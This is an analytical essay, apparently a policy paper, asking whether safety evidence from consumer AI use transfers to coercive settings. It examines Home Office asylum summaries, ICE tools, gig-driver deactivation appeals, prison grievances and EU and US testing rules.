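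Suppose someone writes a tip in Spanish: "I think the man in flat 4 has no papers, though my sister says he has a green card." The model summarises this as "Undocumented man living in flat 4." The summary leaves out the writer's doubt and the evidence against the accusation. Analysts can click a button to translate the original tip into English, but a busy analyst who finds the summary clear has little reason to. If the tip is wrong, the analyst loses some time, but agents may go to the man's home.

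DHS classifies this use as "not high-impact". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes another ICE tool, which uses GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. DHS classifies that tool as high-impact, and in January 2026 it was undergoing testing, an impact assessment and an independent review. The department can defend the difference because federal policy reserves the label for systems whose output is a principal basis for significant decisions. Even so, people who chose to apply for a job at ICE get more formal protection from a language model's mistakes than people reported to the agency.

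### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The Home Office tested its interview summaries on real asylum cases, so its evidence is much more relevant here than evidence from consumer use. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. In the first of two eight-week phases, 60 decision-makers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not.

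The comparison covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Decision-makers with a summary spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing the transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions met the department's standards.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Reviewers checked only a sample of the 429 cases. Even if they had checked them all, and 10% of decisions made without the tool were faulty, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about seven percentage points, so they could easily have missed a rise to 15% with the tool.

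Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested a language model combined with expert review.

The department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, while the department handled an estimated 70,000 cases. If each case had one summary and the 9% rate still held, caseworkers received about 1,600 summaries a month that the pilot would have removed. Premise 2 can therefore fail when a department moves from its own trial to rollout, even if the task is the same and possibly the model too.

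Of those 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed the first check. Specialists then reviewed 56 that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 failed this second review, or 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group points out that both failure rates are well above the pilot's 9%. It also criticises the department for checking only 0.3% of cases. A random sample of 203 would measure the failure rate to within about six points regardless of the total number of cases. The more serious problem is that nobody checked the other 99.7% before caseworkers used them.

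The specialists were applying a different test, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the model got worse. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. After the rollout, according to documents that Illingworth quotes, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting to know the case or if it scored 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also has a question about whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that score alone. A specialist might still reject a summary as not useful if it omitted the claimant's imprisonment, but one that omitted a less obvious decisive fact could pass.

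Ministers respond that the summary is only an aid. In a parliamentary answer in April 2026, Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, they will catch many bad summaries by reading the transcript. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent on the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces reading the transcript. That goes slightly too far, since people read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. The pilot can't settle the matter because it recorded how long people said they took, not which pages they read.

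Pilot users would also have had trouble tracing a suspicious sentence back to the transcript, because the designers left out references to it to keep the tool simple. Of the users who answered the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. No interviewee believed that the summaries had influenced their decisions, though people often misjudge what has influenced them.

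The department's second tool searches country policy documents and summarises what it finds. Users in its pilot saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and they had to open the full document before relying on it. They reported that 82% of queries returned enough information and references. It is easier to check than the first tool because its answers cite their sources. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it. Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

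It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the asylum system as a whole. Open Rights Group found that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Many things besides software affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed the system, but they give ministers little support for claiming that the tools sped it up. According to Bot Mutiny, the Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses its topics for next year.

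### The person in the file

A tenant who asks a chatbot to summarise her dispute with a landlord knows what happened, so she can correct the summary if it says she stopped paying rent in March instead of May. Her correction or thumbs-down may help the developer. An asylum claimant also knows the facts of his case, and he may correct the record of his interview, but he never sees the AI summary, and officials do not specifically tell him that anyone used AI.

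Caseworkers who see the summary judge it by whether it helps them understand a case quickly, and it can do that while omitting something the claimant would consider essential. Electronic Immigration Network quotes a legal opinion, commissioned by Open Rights Group, that warns that the tools "create new text" instead of organising what is already there. A caseworker cannot notice that the summary omits a fact unless they have seen that fact in the original text.

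Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If 22% of roughly 70,000 summaries were faulty, that is about one report for every 2,200 faulty summaries. Caseworkers may have noticed many of the others and worked from the transcript instead, which would have protected the claimants but left the developers unaware of the faults.

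A consumer who asks a chatbot to summarise a report she doesn't want to read won't notice omissions either, so consumer feedback was never a good way to find them. But she usually suffers the consequences herself, and may discover the mistake when a colleague mentions something the summary left out. A caseworker who refuses a claim after reading a misleading summary may never learn of the mistake.

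The Home Office's evaluation had the same omission. Its surveys and interviews covered the decision-makers who used the tools, but it reports no views from claimants or their lawyers. Asking claimants to check a sample of their interview summaries would have been an easy way to look for missing facts, although some would understandably dispute accurate summaries that hurt their case.

### Advice that is safe for some people

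Even when the person affected is also the user, an answer can look safe only because the evaluator knows too little about them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability who might have asked those questions.

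Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again with a client's profile. One answer advised someone who wanted to get in shape for an event to eat slightly less and exercise more. That advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The judge scored the answers about 5, or "safe", when it had no client profile, and scored the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable client. Scores rose slightly for clients of low vulnerability, so the judge did not lower scores whenever it had more information.

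Kempermann and colleagues tested whether real users could avoid the problem by describing their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, starting in one version with the facts professionals considered most relevant and in the other with those users said they would be most likely to mention. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from the judge that was given no information about them. The choice of facts made no significant difference, mostly because the two lists were nearly the same.

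The main weakness is that the researchers did not check the judge model's ratings against those of human experts. Part of the gap could have arisen because the judge had learned to rate responses as riskier when words like "anorexia" appeared. The clients were hypothetical, there were only three for each topic and level of vulnerability, and each conversation consisted of a single question. Kempermann and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

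The study's imagined users chose to ask for advice, could add facts about themselves and could ignore the answer. The study therefore can't show how much harm a language model does to people under coercion, such as asylum seekers or prisoners. It does give reason to doubt that a model with good average results is safe for everyone, even among consumers. A Home Office model also receives far more than five facts about the claimant, because it reads the whole interview. Missing context is less of a problem there than the model writing for someone other than the claimant.

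### What millions of users can establish

A good argument for transfer is that consumers and enforcement agencies need much the same skills from a model, whether it is translating a message or summarising a long document such as an insurance policy or an asylum interview. A model that could not keep track of who did what to whom would have frustrated a great many consumers before any agency bought it.

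Use by large numbers of people is especially effective at exposing rare faults. Suppose a model swaps the names of two people once in every 100,000 summaries. A pilot of 334 cases would have about a 0.3% chance of including even one such error. A million consumer summaries would contain about ten, and the developer could then repair the fault for everybody. Government departments are unlikely to run pilots large enough to find it first.

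Public use helps developers find and repair faults that users can recognise and report. It is less effective for text that few consumers submit, such as a tip in a language with few speakers online. A repair also reaches an agency only if the agency installs the newer model. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so a department that still runs the original version misses later improvements. If it updates, it gets the repairs, but its pilot tested a different model. Updating and rerunning the tests is sensible, and takes little work if the department has kept a set of interviews with summaries that experts have already checked.

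Evidence from consumer use can show that a model is generally competent, for example that it usually writes clear English and follows a story. An agency should consider this evidence when choosing between suppliers, but the evidence can't show how an official will use the model's output or what will happen to the person described in it.

A model can read a document perfectly and still contribute to harm. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, another inventory entry, describes an ICE system called ELITE, in which commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. Officers review the results before deciding where to go. If the model correctly copied an address from a six-year-old warrant, but another family had since moved in, it would score perfectly on a test of address extraction, yet officers who relied on the address would go to the wrong family's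 home.

DHS says that officers check the sources and that ELITE's output is not a principal basis for enforcement decisions. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites reporting and sworn testimony that ICE also uses the system to look for "target rich" areas, where it expects to find many people it could deport. The paper found no public information on the system's accuracy or on how its human review works, so nobody outside the agency can tell how often officers catch an outdated address before acting on it.

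## Complaints and correction when people cannot leave

Premise 5 is that people will notice and correct errors in a new deployment as well as they did in consumer use. Asylum claimants can't report mistakes in a summary they never see, and even people who know about an error may struggle to get it corrected.

Companies usually learn that a product is faulty when customers complain or stop buying it. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* means leaving, for example by cancelling a subscription or quitting a job. *Voice* means trying to change things without leaving, for example by complaining, protesting or suing.

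### What exit does for a product

When people stop using a harmful product, it stops harming them and the supplier loses money. That loss gives the supplier a reason to look for a fault even if nobody has described it.

Suppose a company rents location trackers to a million customers for $10 a month each, and 2% of them cancel because of a fault. The company loses $200,000 a month, so a $1 million repair pays for itself in five months. Now suppose an agency rents the same tracker for 50,000 people it supervises. The fault affects 1,000 of them, but none can send the tracker back, so the company loses no revenue. It has no financial reason to make the repair unless the agency demands it or the contract penalises faults.

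A good consumer safety record may therefore reflect customers' freedom to leave as well as the product itself. Customers who left early avoided further harm, and those who stayed got a product that the company had improved to keep them. An agency that buys the improved version benefits from those changes. But if a fault appears only under the agency's own conditions, the people affected cannot leave, so no lost sales will prompt anyone to repair it.

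Hirschman didn't think exit always worked. If several companies sell equally poor products, each may gain as many dissatisfied customers as it loses. Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality often leave first. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have protested loudest had switched to lorries, and the state-backed railway could manage without their money.

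By the same reasoning, people who can't leave have more reason to complain than people who can. This is the best theoretical argument for premise 5 in a coercive deployment. The argument holds only if people can complain safely and whoever hears the complaint has some reason to act.

A phone's owner pays for it, lives with its faults and decides whether to keep it. In American prisons, prisoners and their families often pay for phone calls, but the prison chooses the phone company. If the company's software wrongly flags a call as suspicious, the prisoner faces the consequences, and only the prison can insist on a repair. In ICE's monitoring programme, taxpayers fund the device, a false alert harms the person wearing it, and ICE deals with the contractor. Similarly, an employer buys an attendance scanner, but a worker may lose an hour's pay when it makes a mistake.

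Operators do have some reason to demand repairs. A false alert in the middle of the night wastes an officer's time as well as frightening the wearer. A strap that makes the wearer's ankle bleed makes no extra work for the officer, so an agency will probably be slower to complain about it.

### One complaint about 38 leisure centres

According to the law firm DLA Piper, Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres on behalf of community trusts, introduced biometric technology at 38 centres in May 2017 to record when staff arrived and left. All 38 used face recognition, and two also scanned fingerprints. In February 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), found that the company and its partner trusts had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees. It ordered them to stop within three months and destroy any biometric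 data they had no legal duty to keep.

Managers had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid and not proactively offered an alternative. The ICO thought the imbalance of power made employees unlikely to feel able to refuse. It also found that Serco had not shown why it needed biometrics when ID cards or fobs were available. According to TLT's *Biometric data and the impact of the ICO's latest enforcement notice*, Serco argued that the scans were necessary for its contracts with employees and served its legitimate interests, rather than relying on consent. The ICO rejected those arguments, so an employer can't avoid the problem simply by not asking workers to agree.

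According to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*, Serco said it had consulted staff beforehand, they had received the technology well, and outside lawyers had called it permissible. TLT adds that the ICO had received only one complaint about the system. The ICO began its investigation because one of its own employees noticed the scanners at a leisure centre.

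One complaint to the ICO, over years of use by more than 2,000 workers, doesn't show whether staff were satisfied with the scanners or complained elsewhere. A vendor could present this record as excellent safety evidence, and might be partly right. The ICO's case was about privacy, and in its announcement the regulator didn't allege that the scanners recorded anyone's hours wrongly. Some staff probably preferred a scan to carrying a fob, but others may have complained to a manager instead of the ICO.

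### Why people don't complain

People may not complain because little has gone wrong, because they don't know how to, or because they are afraid. The number of complaints is roughly

complaints = *H* × *k* × *w*

where *H* is the number of people harmed, *k* the share of them who know that something went wrong and where to report it, and *w* the share of those who are willing to do so. The table uses invented figures for 2,000 workers whose attendance scanner sometimes costs them pay. In each row, the employer initially receives one complaint. It then sends everyone a notice explaining how to spot and report an error, and later adds a confidential route that makes 80% of informed workers willing to complain.

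| Why complaints are few | Harmed (*H*) | Know (*k*) | Willing (*w*) | Complaints at first | After the notice | After the confidential route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm | 2 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 | About 2 |
| No known channel | 200 | 1% | 50% | 1 | 100 | 160 |
| Fear | 200 | 100% | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 160 |

The notice can show that workers have no complaint channel, but it can't show whether they stay silent out of fear or because they haven't been harmed. Only the confidential route can show that, and only if workers trust it. If only one lifeguard works the early shift, a complaint about a 6 a.m. scan identifies that lifeguard even without a name.

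Employers can also count errors without waiting for anyone to complain. They could compare a random week of scanner records with the staff rota and door logs, then check how many of the errors anyone had reported. Of these methods, only an audit like this can find harms the subjects can't see, such as a missing fact in an asylum summary. Former employees are also worth asking because they have less to lose, though they may still need a job reference.

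*Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a study of ride-hailing drivers in Seattle, provides some direct evidence of fear. In focus groups with 16 drivers, it found that anxiety about losing their accounts led to underreporting of unsafe conditions (quoted in Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). Sixteen people are too few to estimate *w*, but the finding shows why a company should not assume workers are satisfied because they make few complaints.

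### When the company does the leaving

People who drive for an app usually depend more on the company than it depends on any one driver, even though they can log off at any time and so seem freer than employees. The company can also close a driver's account, which is known as *deactivation*. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports a New York survey of 341 deactivated drivers, in which 95% said the work had been their main source of income and 88% had bought cars to do it.

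Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber full time for almost ten years when the company deactivated him in September 2022. He told Yoon-Hendricks that two drunk passengers had attacked him and then called the police, who found he was not at fault. He could still drive for Lyft, but he got so much less business that he compared it to working part time. Uber reactivated his account in August 2023. Being able to switch to a competitor limited his losses, but did not make up for most of a year of lost work.

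McErlean and colleagues cite research showing that people leaving prison often rely on irregular gig work. If someone's parole depends on keeping a job, deactivation by a gig platform could threaten their liberty as well as their income.

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To get work, couriers had to confirm their identity with selfies in the app, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* describes his continuous difficulties with the checks before Uber Eats removed him from the app in 2021.

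Manjang brought a claim for race discrimination that October. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that a judge refused to strike out the claim after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023. The parties settled in March 2024, while the case was still at a preliminary stage. *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* (BBC News) reports that Manjang got his account back.

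The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* notes that Uber Eats settled without admitting liability. No tribunal decided whether the software was biased, so the case doesn't prove that it was. Uber says its checks include "robust human review", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*. The case does show how hard correction can be. A phone owner whose face doesn't match can type a passcode instead, whereas Manjang needed the equality watchdog and a union to fund more than two years of litigation. The settlement doesn't show how many other couriers failed the check and gave up.

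### Appeals inside and outside the company

In July 2021 Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers the right to challenge a deactivation through arbitration, with help from a centre run by the Drivers Union. Schwartz and colleagues analysed about 1,400 of the centre's cases. Yoon-Hendricks reports that around 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back, after a median suspension of 111 days.

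*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites the research as showing that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal. The finding covers only drivers who had the union's help, so it does not support a claim that broad. Lyft objected that the study ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review. Drivers with strong cases were probably also more likely to seek help, so 80% is not the share of all deactivations that were wrong.

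The union's own early figure is lower. According to Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, the centre represented 479 drivers in its first six months, and 140 accounts (29%) were back in use by the end of the year. The typical wait was nearly four months, so many of the other cases must still have been open, and the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

Not every successful appeal corrected faulty software. More than half the cases involved what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy in place of an original. Uber said people controlled its evaluation process. A company's review can fail even when the mistake is simple. The Drivers Union describes a couple who bought a new car for $50,000 to drive in shifts. A mechanic wrote 2021 instead of 2022 on the inspection form, and the company deactivated the account for fraudulent documents. The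 couple sent a corrected form and explained the mistake, but the company replied, "Our decision is final." The union chose this example, so it doesn't show how often company appeals fail.

Appeals can also reveal a pattern across cases. The Seattle researchers found that companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They concluded that companies were more likely to deactivate drivers of colour for resolvable problems. This is plausible, but the difference could also arise if drivers of colour with strong cases were more likely to go to the union.

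Two sets of figures on driver reinstatement in New York seem impossible to reconcile. In survey responses collected by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, 95% of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft. The rival Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, said it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*). Uber could not confirm the 4,000 figure.

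Selection could explain much of the gap. If 90% of appeals succeeded and the survey drew on the same appeals, drivers who lost would have to be 171 times as likely to appear in the survey as drivers who won. A ratio that large could easily arise if the organisers mostly approached drivers who were still locked out.

The groups also probably handled different kinds of cases. A guild spokesperson told Wishnia that many drivers lose access over late inspections or missing paperwork and return once they fix these problems, whereas false accusations by riders are harder to disprove. Suppose nine in ten of the guild's cases were about paperwork and 98% of those succeeded, while only 20% of the accusation cases did. The overall success rate would still be about 90%, and a driver facing a false accusation who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate their chances.

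A fair test would give the same cases to company reviewers and an independent arbitrator and report the results separately for each type of case. Better public data may at least make the comparison less speculative. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2025) requires companies covered by a newer Seattle law to report deactivations, challenges and reinstatements. According to Capitol Releases, Colorado also requires ride-hailing companies to disclose deactivations and the results of reconsideration.

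### Grievances in prison

Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, American prisoners generally must complete the prison's own grievance procedure before they can sue in federal court over prison conditions. In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the Supreme Court held that they must follow the procedure's rules, including its deadlines, so a prisoner who files a grievance late can lose the chance to sue. The prison accused of an error therefore controls the first step towards correcting it.

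In *Ross v. Blake* (2016), the court held that prisoners need not use a grievance procedure that is a dead end, that is too confusing for anyone to use, or that staff block through misrepresentation or intimidation. An operator who cites a lack of grievances as safety evidence should have to rule out the same problems.

Many prisoners complain. Kitty Calavita and Valerie Jenness interviewed 120 men in three California prisons for *Appealing to Justice* (2015), and most had filed at least one grievance. Hirschman's theory would predict this, because prisoners can't leave. But officials usually denied the remedy they sought, even though the process had several levels of review.

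A low success rate is as ambiguous as a low number of complaints. The grievances may have been weak, or officials may have been reluctant to find fault with their own institution. An outside reviewer could test this by re-deciding a random sample of the rejected grievances. The California results also cover prison life in general. A prisoner knows when guards have lost his radio, but may have no idea that software has flagged his phone calls, so the willingness to complain that Calavita and Jenness found may not help uncover errors in AI systems.

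### Courts and regulators in place of exit

Consumers are freer than prisoners, but they often can't easily switch companies, for example when their photos, messages and purchases are all tied to one. A product that is hard to leave may have a more informative safety record, because people who suffer from its faults stay in the data. That record is still less informative than one from a coercive deployment when users can turn off the troublesome feature, as they can with Face ID.

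Defenders of public agencies can point out that agencies answer to courts, inspectors and legislatures in ways that most consumer companies do not. The official monitors who reported on children detained under Britain's returns scheme had access that no customer survey could provide. A regulator can order an operator to change a whole system, which one dissatisfied customer cannot do by leaving.

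These institutions can substitute for the ability to leave if they stop the harm soon enough and give the operator a reason not to repeat it. They often act too slowly. Serco had been using its scanners for nearly seven years when the ICO ordered it to stop.

A week later, the regulator acted against the Home Office over a pilot that had put GPS tags on up to 600 migrants on immigration bail. It found that the department had not properly assessed how far the tracking intruded on people's privacy. The regulator ordered it to improve its policies and the information it gave to the people it had tagged, and warned that any future tagging on the same basis would break the law. The campaign group Privacy International had raised concerns in 2022, but the pilot ended in December 2023, before the order. The order therefore came too late to shorten anyone's time on a tag, though it could affect how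 the department used the data it had kept and how it designed later schemes.

A regulator can do much more for individuals when it can reopen their cases. New York City announced that its action against Uber would give up to 10,000 wrongfully deactivated workers a chance to get their jobs back. That is more than twice as many as the Independent Drivers Guild says it helped in a year. A regulator that acts on a whole group can also reach people who never appealed.

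Companies have a serious argument against making reinstatement too easy. Lyft and Uber claim that a new New York City law would force them to keep drivers who threaten passengers, according to Reuters' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). A New York Times investigation, cited by The Colorado Sun (2026), found that Uber received reports of sexual assault or misconduct from more than 400,000 trips between 2017 and 2022. Reinstating a driver by mistake could therefore endanger passengers, but innocent drivers can lose their homes when they are deactivated.

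Back pay helps with this conflict because a company can keep a driver off the road while it investigates, then compensate them if the accusation proves false. Rao and colleagues describe rules in Washington State that base compensation on the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks, with 12% interest. If earnings records are missing or in dispute, the rate is $200 a day. At that rate, a wrongful deactivation lasting 111 days, the median suspension in Seattle, would cost the company $22,200 before interest, so it would lose money much as it does when a customer leaves.

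Washington's agreement with Uber bars appeals over deactivations for assault, harassment or fraud, among other things, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery App Companies Oppose a City Council E-Bike Safety Bill Again* (2025) reports that an Uber representative in New York conceded that the company counts it as fraud whenever a delivery worker strays from the suggested route. Uber may use a narrower definition in Washington, but if a company can decide what counts as fraud, it can block an appeal by classifying a worker's conduct that way.

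Companies can also challenge worker protections in court. By late July 2026, Uber and Lyft had blocked the New York law on driver deactivations (Stephens, 2026, *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC’s new driver deactivation protections*). Unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift the block (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*). A separate New York law gives food delivery workers an appeals process that ends in independent arbitration, and Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing the city over its protections for delivery workers (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*).

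Seattle's newer law, which covers delivery workers, survived a challenge by Uber and Instacart in a federal appeals court in March 2026. But according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the city can't investigate the reasons for a deactivation until June 2027. Until then, it can collect the companies' quarterly figures but can't check whether an individual worker deserved to lose an account.

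## Evidence that would support a coercive deployment

Appeals and regulatory action mostly come after a system has harmed someone. To prevent the harm, an agency needs evidence in advance, from people like its subjects in conditions like theirs. But the people who could best provide that evidence can't freely agree to a test.

### Testing on people who cannot refuse

Until the 1970s, American drug companies routinely tested products on prisoners, who were easy to recruit and observe. The Belmont Report of 1979 warns against choosing subjects for such reasons. It also recognizes that turning prisoners away denies them a choice, while accepting them risks exploiting people who feel they have to say yes.

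Subpart C, a set of federal rules, governs research on prisoners that the US health department conducts or funds. It permits only a few kinds of study, such as research on the effects of imprisonment or on practices likely to improve the participants' health. The review board must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners. Taking part must not affect parole, and the risks must be ones free volunteers would accept. People who live at home with an ankle monitor generally don't count as prisoners, so these protections don't cover them.

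An agency that installs AI for everyday use usually isn't doing research. Federal research rules exclude information that a criminal justice agency collects solely for its own lawful purposes. A prison might need only a contract to use a voice-analysis tool on 5,000 people, while a university that wanted to try the same tool on 50 prisoners would need a review board's approval and would have to let the prisoners decline.

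There are good reasons to keep the research rules strict. Nobody can be sure that a prisoner's consent is free, and looser rules would give companies a cheap supply of test subjects. But rules that block a trial and still allow the deployment expose more people to the same risk, without a review board and often without anyone counting the errors.

Medicine had a similar problem with children. Keeping them out of drug trials left doctors to guess at doses, and since 2003 American law has let regulators require studies in children. The parallel is imperfect, because a parent can refuse on a child's behalf and a doctor usually wants the child to get well, whereas nobody can refuse for a detainee and the agency may have priorities other than the detainee's welfare. Still, it suggests that AI testers should use captive subjects only for questions that stored data and volunteers can't answer, and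 that deployment should be at least as hard to approve as a trial.

### European and American rules

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. A company must submit a plan to the national regulator, and the plan is generally considered approved if the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days. The test may last six months and be extended once for up to six more. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations, and participants may leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* reproduces the Act's definition of consent, which must be voluntary and given by someone who knows everything relevant to the decision.

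Law enforcement may test without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the subjects, and the tester must delete the subjects' personal data afterwards. The European Commission's *Recital 141*, which explains these rules, links the safeguards to the possible consequences of testing for individuals.

The Act defines law enforcement as work on criminal offences and criminal penalties, which seems to include prisons but not asylum offices. Article 60 lists migration, asylum and border control separately in its registration rules, so their absence from the consent exception looks deliberate. An asylum agency would therefore need consent from people whose claims it is deciding, many of whom would doubt they could safely refuse. Outsiders may also learn little from the tests, because companies register tests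 in policing, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public part of the EU's database.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed the main obligations for uses such as policing and migration from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 60 is in Chapter VI, so the testing rules may already be in force, although the requirements that the tests are meant to check are not. Either way, Article 60 permits real-world tests but does not require them.

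*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), White House memorandum M-25-21, requires American federal agencies to apply seven safeguards to *high-impact* AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals and a way to give feedback. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Face recognition by police, location monitoring and risk assessments for bail or asylum fall into categories that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact.

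An agency without access to the underlying model must test it another way, such as by submitting queries and checking the answers. ICE therefore can't skip testing Mobile Fortify just because another agency owns the models.

The memorandum also addresses whether evidence transfers. Vought counts a change in the context of use as a *significant modification* if it would make earlier evaluations misleading, and agencies must plan how they will reassess a system after such a modification. Moving a face matcher from an airport gate to the street would surely qualify.

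But the memorandum sets no maximum error rate, and the independent reviewer of an impact assessment works for the same agency. Pilots are exempt from the seven safeguards if they are small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer, though agencies should still apply the safeguards "where practicable". Pilots must let people opt in and out, but only "when possible". If an agency decides that an opt-out isn't possible for detainees, the group for whom consumer evidence is weakest, it can run a pilot on them with less testing than it would need for a permanent system.

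### Homeland Security's inventories

DHS (2024) reported in December 2024 that 24 of its 29 deployed systems affecting rights or safety already complied with the practices required under an earlier version of the policy. By January 2026 the department listed 238 uses of AI. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 55 as high-impact and another 49 as presumed high-impact but exempt because officials had decided they didn't meet the definition. MeriTalk reports that the border agency CBP and ICE accounted for 32 of the high-impact systems in active use.

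Hendrix also found that more than 80% of the inventory's risk management fields appeared to be empty. If those fields were required only for the 55 high-impact entries, 77% would be empty even with perfect compliance, so the figure is less serious than it sounds. It is more worrying that systems such as Mobile Fortify were in use while their tests were unfinished.

The 49 exemptions depend on what counts as a principal basis. The main example in Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) is a network of surveillance towers that detect people near the border and alert agents. DHS classed the towers as not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to an object. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts decide where they go. Froude goes too far in writing that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement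 tools as high-impact, since Mobile Fortify has that label. But the argument about the towers is persuasive. Vought's memorandum allows a system to be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agent's involvement doesn't by itself rule out that label.

Measurement could help settle part of this dispute. If agents responded to 90% of the alerts and rarely stopped anyone without one, it would be hard to deny that the alerts were a principal basis for the stops. DHS could publish those figures for each exempted system.

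The July 2026 update to the public inventory filled many gaps and created others. FedScoop reports that CBP downgraded an app that travellers use to verify their own identity, gave no justification and deleted the safeguard information it had published. The airport security agency reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact but marked its appeals process "not applicable". ICE disclosed that it had used a translation tool for immigration interviews since June 2025, a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people in its monitoring programme from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The update did not explain why the tool was retired.

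In the same update, dated 12 June, ICE stated that it had established sufficient monitoring of Mobile Fortify for harms to privacy and civil rights. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entry gives no monitoring results or error rate. Readers therefore cannot tell from the entry how often the app names the wrong person. The GAO, Congress's watchdog, had found that the January inventory contained the required information, but it was not checking whether the systems worked. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

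Earlier inventories also left systems out. Lawfare cites lawsuit records showing that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when only 23 appeared in the public list. Some omissions may have been legitimate, such as those made to protect sensitive work, but EconoTimes cites an inspector general's audit that found 66 uses missing from public reporting without a formal justification.

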